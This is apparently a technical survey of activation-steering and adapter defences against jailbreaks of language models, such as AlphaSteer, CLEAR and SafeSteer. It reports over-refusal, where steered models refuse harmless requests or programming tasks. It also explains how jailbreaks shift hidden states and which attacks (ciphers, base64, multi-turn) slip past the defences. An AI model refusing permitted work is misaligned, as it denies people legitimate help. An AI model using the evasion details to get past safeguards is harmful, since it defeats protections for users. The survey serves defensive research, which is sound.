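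The slope limit comes from optimal transport theory. Among functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between the two averages equals the shortest average distance that one set of hidden states must move to become the other. The gradient should therefore point along a short route to refusal. The limit also bounds the total movement. With a step size of 0.05, 20 steps can move a hidden state of Llama-3-8B by at most 1 unit, as long as training has kept the slope within the limit.

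To simulate a jailbreak, Chen and colleagues take the hidden state $h_r$ of a harmful request that the model refuses and compute $h_j = h_r + Rv$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ is the size of the push. They search for directions that, when added at an early layer, change a later layer strongly and in the same way for many prompts. The search uses no examples of jailbreaks. Some directions switch the reply to another language, others add a disclaimer, and many make the model comply. For each harmful prompt, an average of 148 of the 512 directions produced a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B, and 267 did so from Mistral-7B. Many of the states that training treats as jailbroken may therefore still lead to refusals.

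Each round of training searches for directions that lead to points where $f$ is flattest, since steering would fail there, and then makes $f$ steep at those points. When Chen and colleagues left out the search, the defence improved slowly and levelled off at a worse score. They also tried a narrower simulation of jailbreaks that forced every reply to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", but it covered only some kinds of real jailbreak.

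The table compares the method with AlphaSteer. The StrongREJECT column averages over six attacks, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Defence | StrongREJECT score | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 14.9 | 7.4% | 78.3% |
| | AlphaSteer | 5.4 | 24.4% | 76.8% |
| | gradient of $f$ | 4.0 | 16.6% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 59.7 | 1.7% | 43.0% |
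| | AlphaSteer | 5.9 | 25.6% | 42.6% |
| | gradient of $f$ | 5.3 | 20.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 33.3 | 4.6% | 89.9% |
| | AlphaSteer | 4.5 | 25.5% | 85.4% |
| | gradient of $f$ | 4.5 | 23.3% | 85.9% |

On Mistral, this version of AlphaSteer had trained on all six attacks, and the simulation matched it without using any real jailbreaks. The gradient method averaged 4.9 on the five attacks where the GCG-trained AlphaSteer averaged 32.

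Mistral refused 2% of borderline harmless requests before steering and 21% afterwards, even though 500 of the training prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. None of the six attacks spans several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues also warn that requests in ciphers or encodings such as base64 may lead to hidden states that their simulation rarely produces.

### Imitating a system prompt

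Heyman and Vandeputte don't need attacks either, because they define their target with a prompt. They pair each ordinary prompt $x$ with a version $x'$ that also asks for some trait, and the model writes a reply $y'$ to $x'$. The adapter then receives only $x$ and $y'$, and has to make the hidden states match those the model would have had with $x'$ as the prompt.

Suppose the hidden state at one token is $(2,1)$ without the instruction and $(2.6,1.8)$ with it, while at the next token it is $(1,1)$ either way. A gated adapter with $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\alpha=1$ reproduces the prompted states exactly if its gate outputs 1 at the first token and 0 at the second. The loss is the squared distance between the adapter's hidden states and the prompted ones. When the adapter acts at a single layer, Heyman and Vandeputte sum this distance over that layer and all later ones, so an edit that matches the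 prompted state at its own layer but causes mismatches in later layers still increases the loss.

One judge model scores each reply for the trait and another scores it for coherence, and the developer can discard replies that score poorly. The adapter then trains only on cases where the prompt worked, so it may outperform the prompt. The trait score also serves as $\alpha$ during training, so the adapter learns to associate weak examples of the trait with low values of $\alpha$.

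Training the adapter to predict the text of $y'$ scores lower on AxBench, but it can help when a single direction approximates the prompt's effect poorly, because the adapter can produce the same reply by changing the hidden states in a different way.

An adapter trained to copy a safety prompt is likely to share the prompt's weaknesses. Lowet and Kurzeja found that a safety prompt gave little protection against multi-turn attacks. The adapter might work better than the prompt in long conversations, since it acts at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte's benchmarks cover concepts, personality traits and formatting rather than jailbreaks, so they don't test either possibility.

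### Refusing, or answering safely

Chen and colleagues aim for refusal, while Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, prefer a harmless answer that stays on topic. For example, a character in a crime-themed game has to talk about crime and stay in role without producing dangerous content.

Their method, SafeSteer, computes a steering vector for each category of harm $c$, such as terrorism or hate speech:

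$$\omega_c = \text{mean activation on safe text} - \text{mean activation on unsafe text in } c .$$

SafeSteer averages activations from the attention part of a layer over all tokens, then adds a multiple of $\omega_c$ at the same layer during generation. The subtraction that gives $\omega_c$ is in the opposite order from the one that gives the refusal direction. Adding a refusal direction makes a request look more harmful to a safety-trained model, which then refuses it. Adding $\omega_c$ moves the activations towards those of safe text, so that the model continues as if it were writing something harmless.

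When asked for insults to use on a pale person, the unsteered model lists variations on "white as a sheet". The steered model suggests telling the person to get some sun or asking if they feel all right.

On three harm categories, the base version of Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 80%, 85% and 61% of prompts, and steering reduced this to 0.7%, 3.3% and 2.9%. Helpfulness, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, rose in two categories and fell in the third, but stayed below 0.7 throughout. Coherence dropped from about 2.4 to 2.0. The model's replies were poor both before and after steering, so these results are little evidence of whether a good assistant could keep its quality.

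Ghosh and colleagues also steered Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model that converses far better. Its helpfulness stayed between 3.0 and 3.5, close to the unsteered model's score and above those of two earlier steering methods. Between 2% and 7% of its replies were unsafe. However, they list a multiplier of 0.5 for the helpfulness scores and −0.5 for the unsafe replies. If both multipliers follow the same formula, the two results come from steering in opposite directions, and the researchers have not shown that a single setting achieves both.

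The choice of safe text made a large difference. With harmless questions written to match each harm category, SafeSteer cut Llama-2-7B's unsafe replies from 80% to 65% for hate and violence, and from 80% to 55% for physical harm. With unrelated everyday instructions, it cut both to zero. Matched questions share the topic of the harmful ones, so the vector may have little difference to capture. Unrelated instructions may add a change of subject to the vector, so part of the drop in unsafe replies would come from steering the model off the topic it was supposed to stay on.

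Ghosh and colleagues do not recommend SafeSteer as the only safeguard, and found that it sometimes fails on fiction and role-play. A refusal is also easier to verify than a relevant answer, which may contain something dangerous further down. Refusal seems the better target for requests for weapons instructions. A safe answer makes more sense for games or mild abuse, where refusing would do more harm than it prevents.

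### Documents about good conduct

After their jailbreak-trained adapters failed, Lowet and Kurzeja turned to training data without any harmful requests. They used *synthetic documents* (texts written by a language model) that show an AI behaving well in difficult situations. Researchers had already tried training whole models on synthetic documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic later developed the recipe that Lowet and Kurzeja adapted.

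The source text is the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, about 34,000 tokens in 39 sections. Claude Opus 5 turned it into training documents in four steps:

1. **Principles.** The model extracts principles from individual sections. A one-sentence description of the behaviour to counteract, an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests", tilts the selection towards honesty, self-interest and human oversight.
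2. **Scenarios.** It invents situations that put each principle under pressure. A user might have a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by getting around a supervisor. For the advice conversations, 40 principles with ten types of situation and ten cases of each gave 4,000 scenarios.
3. **Drafts.** It writes either a conversation in which a user asks an AI for advice, or a story about an AI character. For a conversation, it also rewrites the user's message to make it more realistic, then answers with the relevant section of the constitution in view.
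4. **Scoring and filtering.** It scores each document for quality and for agreement with the constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja discarded low scores, mentions of Claude or Anthropic, and advice that the scorer had flagged as a refusal.

They then ran nearly the same pipeline on a "careful work" handbook that another Claude model had written for the purpose. The handbook has the structure and tone of the constitution, with sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work", but it doesn't cover ethics, honesty, harm or AI. Its scenarios are about tasks such as cooking, gardening and home repair.

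| | Constitution corpus | Control corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Advice conversations | 1,960 (5.0M tokens) | 1,995 (4.9M tokens) |
| Stories | 16,321 (40.1M tokens) | 16,294 (40.9M tokens) |
| Total | 18,281 (45.1M tokens) | 18,289 (45.8M tokens) |

Lowet and Kurzeja also matched the style of the two corpora so that a comparison of adapters trained on them would not partly measure differences in phrasing. A third of the system prompts in the constitution conversations opened with the label "Deployment context:", and they cut this and similar stock phrases to under 1% of documents. "This assistant" began 60% of the openings in the control corpus but 11% in the constitution corpus, so they reduced the control rate to match.

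Each adapter trains on the ordinary next-token loss,

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ are the adapter's parameters, $x_t$ is token $t$ of document $x$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the adapter raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.20 to 0.25, that token's loss falls from 1.61 to 1.39. The loss skips system prompts. It never mentions harm or refusal, so the defence rests on the hope that an adapter which helps predict good conduct in stories will also produce it in conversations with attackers. An adapter with around 200,000 parameters cannot memorise 45 million tokens, which should favour changes that help on many documents at once. Those include good conduct, but also the style in which Claude writes.

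Experiments with full models give reason for caution. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of several models on documents about a fictional shipping charter, then fine-tuned the models on examples of crew choices. They tested whether the models followed the charter or picked the cheapest crew. With 190 million tokens of documents and fine-tuning examples consistent with either behaviour, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model's answers in conversation still endorsed the charter.

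Training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for rules that appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of these rules with descriptions. Lowet and Kurzeja's corpora consist of demonstrations, which fits this finding. They also attach the adapter after fine-tuning, so no later training can overwrite it. Their adapters improved jailbreak defence even though the corpora contain no demonstration of an AI resisting a jailbreak. Based on the charter results, one would expect only weak learning there.

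### Subtracting what the corpora share

Lowet and Kurzeja train one adapter on each corpus and subtract the control adapter from the constitution adapter. If the constitution adapter adds $s + c$ to a hidden state and the control adapter adds $s + k$, the difference is $c - k$. Here $s$ comes from the shared style, $c$ from good conduct, and $k$ from careful work. The subtraction cancels the style but also pushes the model slightly away from whatever is specific to careful work.

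For LoRA, the difference is another LoRA. Write the constitution adapter's update as $B_CA_C$ and the control adapter's as $B_KA_K$. Place the two $B$ matrices side by side, stack the two $A$ matrices with a minus sign on the control adapter's, and multiply:

$$\begin{pmatrix} B_C & B_K\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} A_C\\ -A_K\end{pmatrix} = B_CA_C - B_KA_K.$$

In Qwen3.5-4B, two rank-4 adapters combine into one rank-8 adapter without further training, and the combined matrices are 2,560 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Subtracting the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately would give the wrong result, because $(B_C-B_K)(A_C-A_K)$ contains the cross terms $-B_CA_K$ and $-B_KA_C$ and adds $B_KA_K$ instead of subtracting it.

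A gated adapter has no such shortcut because of its ReLU. Suppose both adapters learned the same gate but different directions, $v_C$ and $v_K$. Subtracting their parameters would give $w=0$ and $b=0$, a gate that never opens, although the adapters clearly do different things. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore run both on the same hidden state and subtract what they would add:

$$h' = h + \alpha\big[\text{ReLU}(w_C\cdot h+b_C)\,v_C - \text{ReLU}(w_K\cdot h+b_K)\,v_K\big].$$

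In the example with identical gates, this adds the gate's value times $v_C - v_K$, as intended. The subtraction is exact only for a given hidden state at a given layer. During training, each adapter received hidden states changed by its own edits in earlier layers, but the combined adapter receives hidden states that neither adapter produced alone.

The control adapters weakened the model's safety when used on their own, which suggests another explanation for why the difference adapters worked. A control adapter may simply have learned to suppress refusals. Subtracting it would then make the model refuse more, and matching the style of the corpora would hardly matter.

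Lowet and Kurzeja tested this "anti-refusal" explanation in two ways. First, they compared the gated control adapter's directions with the refusal direction and found cosine similarities near zero, about the same as for random vectors. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the constitution adapter's directions are also at right angles to the refusal direction, yet that adapter changes refusals. Second, they ran the control adapters in reverse, at $\alpha=-1$. Reversing an anti-refusal adapter should have strengthened the defence, but the reversed adapters also weakened it and made the model more compliant, which is strong evidence against the explanation. Lowet and Kurzeja conclude that both adapters learn the style of the synthetic text, which pulls the model away from its usual behaviour, and that subtraction removes this shared component. Their account fits the partial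 overlap they found between the two adapters' directions, though they did not isolate the style component.

### From base model to chat model

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Further training turns it into an *instruct model*, which follows instructions and holds conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters on the base versions of Qwen3.5-4B and of Llama and Gemma models, then attached each adapter unchanged to the matching instruct version. This can work only if the two versions still use similar directions for similar things.

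To see whether transferring LoRAs made them worse, Lowet and Kurzeja also trained LoRAs directly on the instruct models. Neither approach was consistently better. The transferred LoRAs defended about as well against single-turn attacks and often did less damage to other skills. For example, difference LoRAs trained directly on the instruct version of Qwen often made it refuse programming tasks. But the directly trained LoRAs seemed better against multi-turn attacks, especially on Qwen, and that is where the method has its clearest advantage over prompting. A developer who worries mainly about long conversations therefore has reason to try both. Lowet and Kurzeja did not make this comparison for the gated adapters.

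Transfer also worked, though less well, for a change to all of a model's weights. Baines and colleagues trained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on their charter documents and added the resulting weight change to the public instruct version. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the model followed the charter more often than a control, but by a smaller margin than models trained through every stage in order. When the researchers replaced this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage over the control shrank to 8 points.

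## Deciding when and how strongly the adapter acts

An adapter that acts at full strength on every input can ruin a model for ordinary use. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal direction to every prompt they gave Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the share of jailbreaks the model refused from 48% to 100%. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, the share it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. The same kind of steering cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in school mathematics from 96% to 1%.

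Lowering the steering strength mostly trades one error for another, because the model refuses fewer harmless prompts but also fewer harmful ones. Joad and colleagues measured refusals over a range of strengths and found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together along every direction they tried, although the directions differed somewhat at moderate strengths.

Krishna and colleagues use a classifier to switch between two sets of output scores depending on the input. Other designs instead scale the change to the hidden states, usually by a number computed once from the prompt.

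### A threshold on the prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a simple gate of this kind, known as CAST. The developer computes a condition vector $c$ from example prompts, and the gate compares the prompt's hidden state with it:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h_{\text{prompt}}, c) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

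CAST checks the condition only while the model first processes the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds $v$ at every later step of the reply. The developer has to choose which layer to check, the threshold $\theta$, and whether the gate opens above or below it.

CAST is very sensitive to these settings. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran CAST's search procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, which selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. With these values, the gate opened on many harmless mathematics problems, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. Sheng and colleagues also found that none of their three models solved a single mathematics problem with CAST. But when Hegazy and colleagues searched thresholds between 0 and 0.06, the Llama model lost only 2.2 points on GSM8K. The problem therefore seems to lie in the calibration rather than in the use of a threshold, but a developer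 cannot know in advance which kind of harmless prompt will open the gate.

Kwon and colleagues tried to make the gate more stable by averaging over layers. They compute the cosine similarity between the last prompt token's hidden state and a refusal direction at each of the $L$ layers, take the mean, and open the gate if the result is positive:

$$g = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\cos\big(h^{(\ell)}, v^{(\ell)}\big) > 0.$$

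If the similarities at three layers are 0.30, −0.05 and 0.05, their mean is 0.10 and the gate opens, but a gate that used only the second layer would stay shut.

The gate's precision is the share of harmful prompts among those that open it, and its recall is the share of harmful prompts that open it. On Llama, averaging over all layers gave 96% precision and 77% recall, compared with 74% and 90% for a single layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer gate opened on nearly every prompt, so its 39% precision was the proportion of harmful prompts in the test. With the averaged gate, Llama kept a GSM8K accuracy of 74.3%.

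However, this gate has a weakness as a jailbreak defence. Kwon and colleagues compute their refusal direction by taking the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average for harmful prompts that it answers. A successful jailbreak is a harmful prompt that the model answers, so its hidden state is likely to point away from this direction and leave the gate shut. Consistent with this, the steered Llama refused as often as the unsteered model, or up to 1.2 points less often, on four sets of harmful requests. Kwon and colleagues were instead trying to make refusals more useful by adding a safe alternative, which only requires the gate to open when the model was already likely to refuse.

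### A controller that scores the prompt

Hegazy and colleagues replaced the hand-set rule with a small trained network, the controller, in a method they call Weighted Activation Steering. The controller takes the hidden states of the last prompt token from the last third of the model's layers. It passes them through one hidden layer of 1,024 units and computes two things: a score $s$ for the whole prompt, and a weight $w_\ell$ between 0 and 1 for each layer $\ell$. At every later step of the reply, the method adds

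$$\Delta h_\ell = \alpha\, s\, w_\ell\, v$$

to the hidden state at each layer, where $v$ is a fixed refusal direction. If $s = 0.9$, $w_\ell = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, a layer adds $0.9\,v$. Because additions accumulate in the residual stream, 32 such layers would add almost $29\,v$ if no later layer cancelled any of it.

The controller is small compared with the model, though much larger than the gates described so far. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the last third comes to ten layers with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The weights between the input and the hidden layer alone number

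$$10 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}024 = 41{,}943{,}040.$$

This is about 0.5% of the model's size, but 256 times as many parameters as in Lowet and Kurzeja's whole gated adapter.

Training pushes the score towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones:

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}\big[(s-1)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmless}}\big[s^2\big].$$

Hegazy and colleagues record the model's hidden states once and fit the controller to them. The model generates no text during this training, so the loss doesn't measure whether steering leads to a refusal. The harmful prompts come from a collection of conversations that Anthropic released, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sources differ in style as well as harmfulness, so the controller may partly learn which dataset a prompt resembles.

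The table gives the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B. ToxicChat consists of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, the jailbreak prompts come from public websites, and AdvBench contains plainly worded harmful requests.

| Test set | No steering | CAST | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 32.0% | 46.0% | 93.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 12.2% | 63.9% | 78.9% |
| AdvBench | 91.5% | 95.7% | 98.8% |

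On Mistral-7B, the refusal rate rose from 27% to 95% on ToxicChat and from 10% to 98% on AdvBench.

These are rates of refusal, which are not the same as harm avoided. Hegazy and colleagues first look for set phrases in the reply, then use GPT-4o to judge less obvious cases. The phrases include "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "I don't" and "designed to", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. They also built the refusal direction from the same list, so adding it tends to make those phrases more likely, whatever the rest of the reply contains. Results from a judge that scored the harmful content itself would be more convincing.

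The steered model did well on ordinary tasks. Llama lost 0.5 points on GSM8K and 2.2 points on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and its answers to general instructions won 49.8% of comparisons with the unsteered model's. But none of these tests uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The win rate dropped to 45.2% at $\alpha = 3$ and 42.1% at $\alpha = 4$, which shows that the score is not exactly zero on ordinary prompts, because changing $\alpha$ would then have no effect on them. Refusals on ToxicChat rose by only about two points over the same range, so $\alpha = 2$ is a sensible choice.

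### Does the controller learn its layer weights?

The controller's loss contains only the score, so its gradient does not train the controller to choose which layers to steer. Hegazy and colleagues say that the controller learns this indirectly, because training improves the hidden layer that the score and the layer weights share. But the gradient changes that hidden layer only to improve the score.

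Let $a = \text{ReLU}(Ux + c)$ be the hidden layer's output for an input $x$. The score is $s = p\cdot a + q$, and the layer weights are $w = \sigma(Va + e)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrix $V$ determines how the hidden layer's output translates into layer weights. Changing any entry of $V$ changes $w$ but leaves $s$, and therefore the loss, exactly the same. So

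$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial V} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial e} = 0.$$

The part of the controller that produces the layer weights receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting values, though an optimiser with weight decay would shrink them a little. Training does change $U$, which changes $a$ and therefore the layer weights, but nothing in the loss favours one layer over another.

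Hegazy and colleagues found that the average layer weights differed between categories of harm, and took this as evidence of learning. But a random matrix $V$ would also produce such differences, because prompts about chemicals and prompts about fraud give different values of $a$, which $V$ turns into different but repeatable layer weights. The average weight was 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected from a sigmoid applied to small random numbers.

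One result is harder to explain if the layer weights are random. When Hegazy and colleagues set every layer weight to 0.5, refusals fell from 93.0% to 71.8% on ToxicChat and from 78.9% to 58.6% on the jailbreak prompts. The total amount of steering dropped by only about 2%, which would explain less than one point of either fall, judging by their results at other values of $\alpha$. The uneven weights may happen to favour layers where steering is more effective, since steering only the last ten layers led to 81.2% refusals and steering only the first eleven led to 52.4%. Or the code may train the layer weights in a way the published loss does not describe. Training the controller from several random starts, or shuffling its weights between layers, would help show which explanation is right. Until then, a developer should treat the score as learned and the layer weights as unexplained.

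### A gate on a LoRA

*CLEAR* (2026) uses a gate to scale a LoRA instead of a fixed direction:

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h,$$

where $h$ is the input of a weight matrix $W$, $\Delta W$ is the LoRA's update, and $g$ is a gate value between 0 and 1. At $g = 0$ the layer computes exactly what it would have computed without the adapter, and at $g = 1$ the adapter has its full effect. The LoRA has rank 8 and acts on the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

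CLEAR computes $g$ by averaging the prompt's hidden states from three middle and later layers and feeding the result to a small network that ends in a sigmoid. Averaging keeps the gate small, at about 2.1 million parameters on Llama-3-8B, a twentieth of what Hegazy and colleagues' controller uses for ten separate layers.

The training data are 261,559 prompts from WildJailbreak, about half of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts disguise their intent, and some of the harmless ones imitate the style of a jailbreak. CLEAR trains the gate and the LoRA together on three losses:

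- **Classification.** A harmful prompt costs $-\log g$ and a harmless one $-\log(1-g)$, with extra weight on the disguised and imitation prompts.
- **Separation.** For each pair of a harmful prompt $u$ and a harmless prompt $s$ in a batch, the loss is $\max\{0,\; m - (g_u - g_s)\}$. With $m = 0.7$, the margin in one of the experiments, gate values of 0.6 and 0.3 cost 0.4. Pairs in which the harmless prompt scores higher count for more.
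- **Safe replies.** The LoRA learns to predict safe replies to harmful prompts, with a penalty on the size of $\Delta W$. It never trains on harmless prompts.

$g$ appears in the loss on the replies, unlike the layer weights in Hegazy and colleagues' controller. If the gate gives a harmful prompt a low value, the LoRA has less influence, the safe reply becomes harder to predict, and the loss rises. This loss can only train the gate to open, so any training to close it has to come from classification and separation.

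On Gemma-2-2B, the separation loss and the extra weighting clearly helped. With plain classification, the attack success rate was 3.25% and the model refused 14.4% of harmless XSTest questions. With the full set of losses, these rates fell to 0.00% and 9.6%.

The model first processes the prompt with the LoRA switched off to compute $g$. It then processes the prompt again with the LoRA at strength $g$ and keeps this value for the entire reply. This roughly doubles the computation needed to process the prompt, which adds little for a short question but could add a lot for a long document.

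The next table compares CLEAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with full fine-tuning and a LoRA without a gate. The attack success rate comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a classifier that judges the replies.

| Method | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest questions refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06% | 66.76% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00% | 10.8% | 66.34% | 63.86% |
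| LoRA without a gate | 0.00% | 6.4% | 66.72% | 64.18% |
| CLEAR | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.46% | 63.62% |

All the defences nearly eliminate successful attacks, so the gate's benefit is in preserving the model's performance on harmless questions. CLEAR loses 1.6 points in mathematics, compared with 8.3 for the LoRA without a gate, and refuses fewer harmless questions. On MMLU, however, CLEAR loses 3.1 points, slightly more than the LoRA without a gate. If the gate stayed shut on these questions, the score would not change, so the gate must be at least partly open on many of them.

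The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect either, because CLEAR trains its LoRA only on harmful prompts, while the other methods train on the WildJailbreak data without this restriction. Running CLEAR's LoRA with $g$ fixed at 1 would show how much the gate contributes. CLEAR's advantage was also smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 41.6% on GSM8K, compared with 38.2% for the LoRA without a gate, but refused 9.6% of harmless questions, compared with 4.4%.

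### How far apart are the gate values?

For the Qwen2.5 models, *CLEAR* reports the difference between the gate's average values on harmful and harmless prompts, and the gate's AUC for telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

| Model size | Average difference in $g$ | AUC | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.09 | 0.78 | 22.50% → 0.25% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.88 | 6.25% → 0.25% |
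| 3 billion | 0.09 | 0.92 | 15.50% → 0.25% |
| 7 billion | 0.24 | 0.96 | 29.00% → 2.00% |

These differences are small for a number between 0 and 1, but the gate's selectivity also depends on the averages themselves, which the table in *CLEAR* does not include. If the averages were 0.10 and 0.01, harmful prompts would get ten times as much of the adapter as harmless ones, and a large $\Delta W$ could make up for the low values. If they were 0.60 and 0.51, harmless prompts would get 85% as much of the adapter as harmful ones, and the gate would hardly be selective.

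Mathematics scores on the Qwen models barely changed, and the largest model's score stayed at exactly 82.18%. The gate may have closed on mathematics prompts, or the adapter might do little harm to mathematics even without a gate. Distinguishing these explanations would require results for an ungated LoRA on the same models. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.0% to 6.4% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 16.4% to 20.8% on the 3-billion-parameter model, so the adapter acted strongly enough on some harmless prompts to change the reply.

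A high AUC does not rule this out, because it measures only the order of the gate values. If every harmful prompt scored 0.52 and every harmless one 0.50, the AUC would be 1, but the adapter would act almost equally strongly on both groups. A classifier could still separate them with a threshold of 0.51, but CLEAR multiplies the LoRA by the raw value. An operator judging such a gate should ask for the distribution of $g$ on their own traffic.

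### Steering only along directions that harmless prompts leave unused

Sheng and colleagues build selectivity into the shape of the adapter. Their method, AlphaSteer, computes the steering vector from the hidden state with a matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta h.$$

Ideally, $\Delta h$ would be zero for every harmless prompt and equal to a refusal direction $r$ for every harmful one.

Sheng and colleagues use the hidden states of 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and require $\Delta H_b = 0$, so that $\Delta$ maps each of these states to zero. Each row of $\Delta$ must therefore be at right angles to all of them. Vectors that meet this condition form the *null space* of $H_b$ (strictly, its left null space).

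They find the null space from the matrix $H_bH_b^\top$. For any vector $x$,

$$x^\top H_bH_b^\top x = \|H_b^\top x\|^2,$$

which is zero exactly when $x$ is at right angles to all the harmless states. The eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the product $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ removes from a hidden state everything that lies along directions the harmless prompts use. If $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, then $\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta P H_b = 0$ for any choice of $\tilde\Delta$.

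That leaves $\tilde\Delta$ free for the harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues collect the hidden states of 2,000 of them in a matrix $H_m$, fill a matrix $R$ with copies of $r$, and minimise

$$\|\tilde\Delta P H_m - R\|^2 + \beta\,\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2,$$

where the term in $\beta$ discourages large entries. This is a regression problem with an exact solution, so it needs no gradient training:

$$\tilde\Delta = R H_m^\top P\,\big(P H_m H_m^\top P + \beta P\big)^{+},$$

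where the plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one.

Three dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose the harmless hidden states fill the plane of the first two axes, with examples such as $(1,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The only unused direction is the third axis, so $P$ keeps a hidden state's third coordinate and sets the others to zero. Let the refusal direction be $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and let there be one harmful training prompt, at $(1,1,2)$. After projection it becomes $(0,0,2)$, and with $\beta = 0$ the solution is

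$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.3\\0&0&0.4\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the harmful state, $\Delta(1,1,2)^\top = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which is exactly the refusal direction. A new harmless state at $(3,-1,0)$ gets zero, so it doesn't change at any strength. With $\beta = 1$, the harmful state would get only 80% of the shift.

Because all the columns of $R$ are identical, the solution always has the form $\Delta = r a^\top$ for some vector $a$. In the example, $a = (0, 0, 0.5)$. Steering therefore comes down to

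$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a\cdot h)\,r,$$

which is the gated direction without its ReLU and with a detector $a$ that ignores whatever harmless prompts have in common. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $\Delta$ has 16.8 million entries, but an operator could store it as two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticises AlphaSteer as hard to interpret because its behaviour comes out of three interdependent calculations. Written in this form, though, it produces one readable number per layer for each hidden state. The same paper's own gate did have a better trade-off between steering and MMLU accuracy on all three models it tested, most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B.

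Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | no steering | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
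| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

Its weakest result was 63% on Llama against requests hidden in a cipher. GSM8K accuracy was measured on only 100 questions, so the three-point gain on Llama is too small to be meaningful.

The guarantee for harmless prompts is weaker in practice than in the algebra. In real data the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero but not exactly zero, and Sheng and colleagues treat them as zero. In the toy model, suppose one harmless prompt had the state $(0, 1, 0.1)$. The developer could count the third axis as unused and accept a small push on that prompt, or count it as used and lose the defence. A larger and more varied collection of harmless prompts makes this choice harder, because it leaves fewer directions unused. The guarantee also covers only prompts that resemble the 14,000 in the sample. In Chen and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer made all three models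 refuse many more harmless requests.

### When harmful and harmless prompts look alike

No gate can treat a harmful and a harmless prompt differently if their hidden states are identical where the gate is computed. The designs then fail in different ways, which can be predicted from their formulas.

Suppose 30% of the training prompts near a hidden state are harmful and 70% are harmless. Hegazy and colleagues' controller minimises $0.3(s-1)^2 + 0.7s^2$, which has its minimum at $s = 0.3$. CLEAR's classification loss, without its extra weights, also has its minimum at $g = 0.3$. The separation loss doesn't change this, because the difference between two identical gate values is always zero. Both methods therefore apply about 30% of the full intervention to every prompt in this region. This may be the worst choice, because a partial intervention can be too weak to stop the harmful replies but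 strong enough to spoil the harmless ones.

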